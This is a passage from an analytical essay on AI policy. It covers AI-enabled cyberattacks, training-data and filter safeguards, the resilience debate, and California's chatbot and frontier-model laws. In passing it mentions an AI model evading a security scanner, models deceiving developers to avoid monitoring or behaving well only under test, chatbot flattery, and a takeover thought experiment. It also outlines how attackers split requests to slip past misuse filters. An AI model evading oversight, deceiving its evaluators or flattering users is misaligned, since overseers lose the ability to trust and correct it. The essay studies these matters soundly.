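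Attacks on infrastructure can do worse harm than data theft. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) described an August advisory about attackers using AI to prepare attacks on the small industrial computers that control pumps and other machinery. American agencies warned that such attacks could cause safety incidents and spread from one connected system to another. At that stage the attackers were searching for targets and developing their tools, and they too were relying on known flaws.

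Most of the FBI's advice would have been familiar ten years ago, but some of it was new. Because the agents move so quickly, the bureau recommended cutting off compromised accounts automatically and having staff review the decision afterwards. It also noted that occasional tests by human experts measure only how well a network withstands attackers working at human speed. Even organisations that have followed good practice for years may therefore need to change their defences.

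### Removing attack material from training

Developers can also try to make their models less useful to attackers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

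The remedy doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model. That fits Ren and colleagues' finding that many safety scores rise and fall with general capability. Breaking into a computer takes much the same knowledge of programs and networks as maintaining one, and Moonshot could hardly remove that knowledge from a model it was selling to programmers.

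An invented example shows how much the difference might matter in a long attack. Suppose an attack needs *n* steps in a row, the model succeeds at each attempt with probability *p*, and it can make *k* attempts at each step. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*

If an attack has ten steps and we treat the test scores as values of *p*, the model would succeed 37% of the time without the remedy and 12% with it, given one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each step, it would succeed 99% of the time without the remedy and 93% with it, so the remedy would make hardly any difference. The previous model would succeed only about 3% of the time even with three attempts at each step.

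The example suggests that Moonshot's remedy helps much more when defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out than when nobody watches the network and an agent can keep trying. Real attacks are more complicated than this example, though, and a test score is an average over easy and hard tasks.

Moonshot also published the model's parameters in November and cannot take them back. Anyone with enough attack material can use it to fine-tune a copy of the model. The experiments with insecure code showed how much a few thousand examples can change a model, but not how easily fine-tuning would restore this skill. A criminal gang with little expertise might not bother, but a government planning a large attack has the staff and money to do it, so the remedy probably protects less against large attacks than against small ones.

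It is unknown whether the remedy has prevented any attacks. The British and Japanese increases began before the model came out, so they can't be used to judge its effect. The test does show that the remedy made this model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but also that the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

### Filters and a pause

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can run software that examines requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also improve this filter after release and close the accounts of people who keep testing its limits, but none of these measures works on a model that people have downloaded.

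On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic evidently did not assume that filters good enough for its existing products would be good enough for the next ones. Many people who make the continuity claim are less cautious about transfer.

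Small attacks help developers improve their filters. Ordinary criminals regularly make real attempts, so a developer can measure how many attempts a filter stops and how many honest security professionals it obstructs. A filter improved this way should also make a large attack harder.

But the filter's success rate against ordinary criminals will overstate how well it protects against a determined state. A well-funded attacker can divide a plan into requests that each look innocent, spread them over many accounts, and use another company's model for whatever the filter blocks. The security scanner that OpenAI's model evaded had the same weakness. The illegal resellers that the NCSC described make the problem worse, because a company that closes an account may never learn who was using it.

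The pause avoids some of these problems because people cannot misuse a model they cannot access. It does not affect models already on the market or those of other companies. It can give defenders time, but how much that helps depends on how soon a rival releases an equally capable model and what defenders do before then.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society should put most of its effort into using that time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did and that people can stay in control of it. They recommended addressing catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse or accidents, rather than by restricting who has the technology.

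Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The main alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. This was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Governments that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would have to license models, restrict downloads and keep tightening the rules. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then make all of these controls ineffective at once.

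Resilience comes from many defenses rather than a single barrier. When worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, began causing billions of dollars of damage, governments left access to the internet open, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested and updated their software more systematically. These measures work against both teenagers and armies, with or without AI.

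Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that software has long been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download programs that test other software with far more unusual inputs than a person could try. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Restricting the programs would have hurt defenders. The American government did try to restrict encryption, arguing that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

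This is a strong argument for continuity in cybersecurity, and it explains the NCSC's finding well. If most attacks exploit neglected weaknesses, repairing those weaknesses protects people from attackers of every size. It would also help against a misaligned model that tried to break into other computers, because the repairs work whether or not anyone predicted the attacker's motives.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public offices in real danger during the change. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think government action might have reduced the harm. They also accept that restricting access may help for a short time, and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start.

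### Too slow, or without precedent

Much of the case against relying on resilience comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of how technology spreads. In the 2025 essay they argued that organisations take decades to make full use of a new technology because they have to change how they work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric power until they redesigned their factories around it. But a year later the two acknowledged that attackers do not have to wait for any organisation to change. If a small hospital adopts AI defences as slowly as factories adopted electricity, while criminals adopt AI attacks in weeks, the hospital will be exposed for a long time.

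People who work in defence have similar worries. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

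Defence can sometimes spread quickly, though. Volunteers and companies fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system in one month, and a browser maker can send a repair to millions of people overnight. Owners of older or more complicated systems take longer to install repairs. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers more flaws. A hospital that cannot interrupt its machines to install these updates remains exposed to the flaws they fix.

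Governments have not moved quickly either. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that resilience needs money and cooperation from many organisations, and that the American government is not known for organising this well. Restricting a few companies is easier. Japan announced an emergency programme in November that included AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). By then, its companies had reported the leak of about 260 million personal records.

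The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different objection, which the May 2026 essay replied to. He argued that AI acquires abilities that even its developers do not expect, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to its dangers. For cyberattacks, this would mean an attack with no earlier, weaker version that anyone could practise defending against.

There are signs that such attacks are becoming possible. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The testers had not planted a flaw in it for the models to find. The autumn attacks exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix, but models that can find flaws on their own might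 not need those weaknesses. Good practice would still limit how far an intruder could get, but it would no longer be a reason to expect nearly every attack to fail.

Large attacks can also differ from small ones because organisations share suppliers. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of an outage in any month. If they run separate systems, about ten fail in a typical month, rarely more than twenty, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If they all depend on one supplier with the same 1% chance of failure, usually none fails, but about one month in a hundred all 1,000 fail together. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, but the second group has a better than even chance of going five years without an outage, during which its managers would learn nothing about the danger.

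Japan has already had a mild version of this. In *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), Jiji Press reported that one attack in November on a company that distributes information for other businesses caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. A company could have lost its customers' data this way even if its own computers were secure. MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted 52 breaches at cloud suppliers that month, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer.

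These objections weaken the idea that resilience makes restrictions unnecessary, but they do not show that nonproliferation is enough on its own. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the gap of a few months, a government that relied on restrictions alone would soon face the same attacks with its hospitals still neglected. A delay of a few months is still useful if organisations use it to install updates and find substitutes for suppliers they all share, and defenders who are already behind need that time most.

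### Biological weapons

Thompson worried about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan gave much the same answer for both. They accept that AI may make some information easier to get. But using a disease as a weapon also takes materials, special equipment and practical skills that people learn only in a laboratory. Society can make those things harder to obtain without controlling AI. For example, companies that make genetic material to order can screen orders better, and governments can track dangerous materials. These precautions help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

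They are sensible precautions, but defenders can learn much less about whether they work. Japanese companies reported 830 data breaches in sixteen days, and defenders could learn from each one which defence had failed. Biological attacks are very rare. In the best-known recent one, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. Nobody can estimate from one such case how well order screening would stop the next attempt. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to get dangerous help from AI themselves. These exercises are valuable because real attempts are so scarce, but the experts can find only the gaps they think to look for.

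Ordinary disease outbreaks are small biological events. Health services that deal with influenza every winter get practice in detecting disease, treating patients and producing vaccines, which would help after a biological attack. But influenza is not a present-day AI harm, so a government that wanted this practice would spend money on public health. Work on biased algorithms or chatbot flattery would contribute almost nothing to this kind of preparation.

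Recovery is also usually easier after a cyberattack than after an epidemic. A company can restore stolen or damaged files from a backup, and a software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and deaths can't be reversed. Because learning from the first serious failure is a reasonable plan for most computer networks but a terrible one for a pathogen that spreads between people, the case for restricting what models reveal is much stronger in biology, even if a restriction holds for only a few years.

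Continuity therefore seems strongest where small and large events share both methods and defences, and where the small ones happen often enough to show which defences work. Most cyberattacks of autumn 2026 meet these conditions, but biological weapons mostly don't, because defenders see so few attempts. Shared methods alone are not enough. A defence can stop hundreds of separate break-ins and still fail when a common supplier goes down, and industrial companies have found that they can have few minor accidents and still face a high risk of a major one.

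An attack on a water company would only partly meet the condition. The intruder would probably get in through the kind of neglected weakness that thieves use every day, so the company's experience with thieves would help keep the intruder out. That experience would be of little use once the pumps had stopped. The staff would need to have practised running the pumps by hand and supplying a city from other sources, and years of ordinary data breaches might never give them a reason to try.

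## Laws on chatbots and laws on catastrophe: do they help or hinder each other?

The example of the Dutch privacy regulator gives some support to the institution-building version of the continuity claim, but California offers a closer test. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic AI risk and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots. Some large AI companies probably have to obey both.

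### The case for oversight at every stage

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), had already argued in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that such laws would help each other. They wrote that serious harms of either kind call for oversight when a company designs, trains, releases and later modifies a model. For example, a hiring program might prefer men because a company mostly hired men in the past. A regulator who sees only the program's decisions will find the discrimination late, but one who can inspect training can ask what data the program learned from. That regulator can later ask the maker of a much more capable model which dangerous abilities it tested for.

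Their best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic answers, odd behaviour in new situations, and how much dangerous information the model holds. They also thought that liability for accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars, would lead companies to test more carefully. They expected that legislators could amend an existing law more easily than write a new one.

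Tokson and colleagues also argued in the opposite direction, that fear of catastrophe can bring votes and money to AI regulation from people who would never have campaigned about privacy or discrimination. This gives people who care only about present harms a reason to welcome talk of extinction, which the continuity claim does not.

The argument is plausible for a single comprehensive law with one regulator. But it was made without any such law to examine, and American legislators have mostly written separate laws for separate harms.

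### A chatbot law and a frontier law

The chatbot law, SB 243, followed the deaths of young people who had confided in chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide. About two weeks later, the California Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

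The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not offer the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

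The frontier law, SB 53, followed Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which is described in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Legislators built SB 53 around that advice.

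The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

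| | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | SB 53 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators that offer companion chatbots to Californians | Developers of the largest models; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Disclose that the chatbot is a machine; publish and follow a suicide-prevention procedure; protect known minors | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers |
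| Harm threshold | Injury to one person is enough for a lawsuit | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Reports go to | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 2027 | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering an incident |
| Who enforces it | Injured people, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
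| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026; a newer law replaces its rules for minors | In force since January 2026 |

The thresholds leave a wide gap between the laws. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if many deaths would come from a single incident in which a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. That definition excludes a chatbot that encouraged a hundred teenagers to harm themselves, one by one over a year, and the hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

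The laws come closest to each other in their reporting rules. A frontier developer must report even a single injury if it resulted from "loss of control" of a model, a term the legislature did not define. The developer must also report any model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI model that worked its way past a security scanner resembles this description. But the developer is the first to judge whether such an event is serious enough to report.

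### What the duties have in common

Both laws make companies publish their safety procedures and report to a state office. Neither sets a standard for how well the procedures must work, and both leave the state heavily dependent on what companies choose to count.

Legislators weakened SB 243's reporting requirements before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an earlier version that would have required operators to report how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law instead requires them to report how often they referred someone to a crisis service. A low number might mean that few users were in distress, or that the chatbot failed to notice those who were. Legislators also dropped the earlier version's requirement for independent audits.

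SB 53 drew similar complaints. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

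The two kinds of law therefore overlap mostly in form. An official who spends years reading chatbot companies' reports will learn how companies make weak procedures look strong, which would help in regulating any industry. But the official will not learn how to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under these laws, reports on chatbots and reports on catastrophic risk also go to different offices.

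Enforcement differs too, and violating the chatbot law can cost a company more. If 2,000 people could each show that a single failure had injured them, they could together claim at least $2 million under SB 243, twice the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's duties. A company's lawyers may therefore worry more about the chatbot law, even though legislators wrote SB 53 to prevent mass deaths.

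### Whether one law helped the other pass

There is little sign that either law helped the other pass. They had different authors and histories. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators cited AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not mention companion chatbots or their young users. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, two days after its vote on SB 243, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Sympathy for bereaved parents evidently did not produce near-unanimous support for SB 53.

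The two causes share some supporters and opponents. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, later supported a stronger chatbot law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet, an industry association, sought amendments to SB 53. It later raised concerns about the stronger chatbot bill as well. There is therefore some basis in California for Casper's hope in 2022 that people worried about extinction could find allies among people worried about present harms. Showing that the alliance changed a vote would require evidence from the legislators.

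Congress has also kept the subjects apart. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same Wednesday in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a senior Senate Democrat separately presented a plan for catastrophic risks.

Laws on one kind of harm can also threaten laws on the other. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, for three years, bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The draft would clearly block SB 53. It might also block a state law that made developers test their models for discrimination during training, in which case people concerned about present harms would lose a protection in exchange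 for a federal law on catastrophe. Companion chatbot rules would probably be at less risk because they mostly concern a service, not how a company builds the model inside it.

### Adam's Law and the need for auditors

California returned to regulating chatbots in 2026. In 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the advocacy group Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected that the subject should go through the legislature, and the two dropped the measure.

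The legislators who wrote the replacement, SB 1119, named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The same package also limited teenagers' use of social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

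Adam's Law replaces the rules for minors in SB 243 with much stricter ones. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties begin that July, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits and assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Eichen and Leong expect the law to apply to some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions.

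This looks much like SB 53, under which developers also publish a safety document and must report on every new or substantially modified model. Legislators may have borrowed its structure. If so, a law about catastrophe helped to protect children, which is a benefit in the opposite direction from the one the continuity claim describes. But the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since the audits, for example, had already appeared in the early version of SB 243.

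Chatbot audits are the best case in California for the view that laws on chatbots build institutions that laws on catastrophe can use. State law does not require audits of frontier developers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two recent laws deal with auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of auditors with government credentials, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification of AI systems. If California later requires audits of frontier models, it will already have firms that audit chatbots for a living and officials who know which of them do careful work. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, will also receive the chatbot audits and oversee a system for reporting incidents involving children.

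Still, an auditor who can check whether a chatbot refers suicidal teenagers to a crisis line may not know how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. The skills that carry over are more ordinary: insisting on seeing original records, noticing missing data, and refusing to let the client write the conclusions. Accounting scandals suggest that auditors struggle to keep up even these practices when the company they audit pays them.

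Timing is also a problem, because the July 2026 version of Adam's Law gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write the rules for audits. In *Trust but Verify*, an analysis of how California should carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that the state still needs more people who can evaluate models and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. If that kind of AI arrives soon, chatbot audits that begin in 2028 will not have trained many evaluators by then.

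Ziosi and colleagues nonetheless defend the cautious design of SB 53. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under the law, companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials can use that evidence to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Legislators who accept this reasoning are building an institution for catastrophic risk directly and do not need to wait for one to develop from a chatbot law.

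Adam's Law comes closest to technical work on misalignment in its provision on flattery. Operators are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive praise and flattery of children. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill, cited research in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A company that has to satisfy an auditor on this point needs a way to measure flattery, which OpenAI's approval process lacked in April 2025. Such a measure would be useful for adults too, but it would do less to detect a model that misleads the people evaluating it without flattering them.

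### An old consumer law and the frontier companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the clearest example of an existing institution taking up frontier safety. Since 1938 it has had the power to protect consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

A year later, the FTC was investigating safety incidents at the companies that build the most capable models. The inquiry began that summer, and the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded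 testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

A company that tells customers it tests every model for dangerous behaviour and then skips the tests may have deceived them, whether the danger is bad medical advice or a model that escapes control. The FTC can pursue such deception without a law on catastrophic risk. SB 53 could make that work easier, because companies now have to publish promises that investigators can compare with internal records.

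The FTC has not yet shown that its inquiry makes anyone safer, though. The agency generally acts after a company has misled or injured people, and a developer that openly said it was taking a terrible risk might not deceive anyone. The FTC can also call a practice unfair without any deception, but it must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. For a danger with no precedent, its lawyers would have to prove in court that the injury was likely.

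### Separate treatment in Britain and the European Union

The British government has moved away from combining the two concerns. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It still addresses some present harms through a team on criminal misuse, which studies problems such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Officials evidently thought that some present harms, but not discrimination, belonged with the study of catastrophe.

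A narrow institute can hire specialists and avoid political arguments about which opinions a chatbot should express. But its staff will gain no experience with cases like the Dutch scorecard, and people who suffer discrimination won't benefit from its unusual access to the largest models.

The European Union covers both concerns in one law, the AI Act of 2024, but in separate parts. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets welfare benefits, must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These rules would have applied to the Dutch benefits model. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test their models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of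 California's threshold.

The two parts have moved at different speeds. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine their providers from August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Rules against the present harm thus fell behind rules against the larger danger, which shows that one law can cover both concerns without treating them equally. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready, so this is not evidence that concern about catastrophe had crowded out concern about discrimination.

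Combining them also carries a political risk, because one decision can remove both. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both sets of rules in a day. Separate state laws are harder to remove together. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier models, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were passing more AI laws six months after the president warned them not to.

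### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, revived the distraction argument in an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He accepted that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he feared that if the public came to think of AI mainly as something that might kill everyone, nobody would be able to discuss anything else. He wanted governments to encourage uses of AI that help workers instead of replacing them. He also wanted more thought about AI's benefits, such as tutoring.

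Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested part of this idea. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured participants' concern about both catastrophe and present harms.

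People who read headlines about AI catastrophes such as extinction became more afraid of catastrophe but stayed as concerned as before about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which suggests that concern is not a fixed quantity. Every group worried much more about present harms than about future disasters. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

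This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which concerns what ordinary people worry about, but much weaker evidence about money and legislation. A survey respondent can worry about every risk at once, but a foundation that gives $4 million of a $10 million budget to research on extinction has only $6 million left for other work. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test the reverse effect, whether stories about biased software make people less concerned about extinction. Someone who fears that the continuity claim will lead governments to neglect catastrophe would want that experiment.

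The laws of 2026 give little support to Mollick's complaint as it applies to children. California's legislators were paying close attention to frontier models that year and still passed Adam's Law almost unanimously. But Mollick's example was jobs, and the passage of a chatbot law doesn't show whether legislators have neglected jobs.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* makes a stronger case about money. Müller and Spielkamp, who work at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm from automated decisions, object that some donors compare risks by multiplying the chance of an outcome by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. That saves an expected 8,000 lives if the donor counts only the 8 billion people alive today. If the donor also counts 10 trillion people who might live in future, it saves 10 million, and no programme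 to correct welfare decisions can compete. Yet the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Müller and Spielkamp think that work on present and future harms could inform each other in theory, but not when one side's method always gives its own cause priority. They point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

They are right that such a calculation leaves little room for the rights of people alive now, but many people fear catastrophe without relying on it. Anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate of the risk has enough reason to act without counting future generations. SB 53 doesn't depend on the calculation either, since its threshold is more than 50 people.

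The $336 million is also not evidence that anyone took money from work on present harms. Donors might otherwise have spent it on malaria or farm animals. In November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI that serves the public, including protection from present harms. To show that the two causes compete for money, someone would have to find donors who moved money from one to the other, or show what donors would otherwise have funded.

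### Which messages win support

The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with two other organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that campaigns about everyday concerns could make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that also reduce its larger risks.

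The first half of this fits the Zurich experiments and the votes in California, where a bill about children passed more easily than one about catastrophe. The second half repeats the institution-building argument, which the same votes support less well. People demanded protection for children and got a law that provides it. Adam's Law may produce useful auditors, but it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Campaigners who want such tests will still have to ask for them, and voters might then feel misled about the purpose of the earlier campaign.

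### A divided research field

Legislators take advice from researchers. Roytburg and Miller mapped which researchers wrote papers together and found that they mostly work in separate camps. Two studies from 2026 look at what the papers contain.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field, and again on how much it combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to build connections with it, and 32 attacked it.

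The word "disengaged" makes this sound more hostile than it is. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field, and a study of privacy in hospital records has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover. The small number of attacks suggests that researchers seldom bring the public dispute into their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields worry about opaque models, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. They propose that the two fields work together on shared problems without first agreeing on values. For example, an auditor who needs access to a company's records faces one of these problems regardless of which danger the audit covers.

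In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) are less optimistic. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

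This shows that safety research has grown very fast with little attention to discrimination, but not that it has displaced the study of discrimination. The three ethics conferences in the sample published 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, and their share of the total rose from 2.0% to 2.3%. The method also makes the fields look more separate than they are, because each paper was put in a single category even if it dealt with both subjects.

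Silva and Oduro raise a more troubling concern about a research field's definition of safety becoming official. Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks for those same dangers. One exception is the chip company NVIDIA, whose framework also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and has an ethics committee review such cases. Other developers could copy that provision without weakening their precautions against catastrophe. It is unclear whether California's attorney general could hold them to it, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

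## Present harms that add up: the accumulation scenario

SB 53 treats a danger as catastrophic only if it could do enormous harm in a single incident. In the accumulation version of the continuity claim, smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived, and no single incident need do enormous harm before that shock. If this version is right, reducing the smaller harms would directly reduce catastrophic risk.

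### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted two paths to existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the possibility that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, abruptly causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. She illustrated it with a thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system takes control of computers, factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and it removes the people who might switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts the system's growing control.

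Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that build up over time, "weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." Kasirzadeh compared this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

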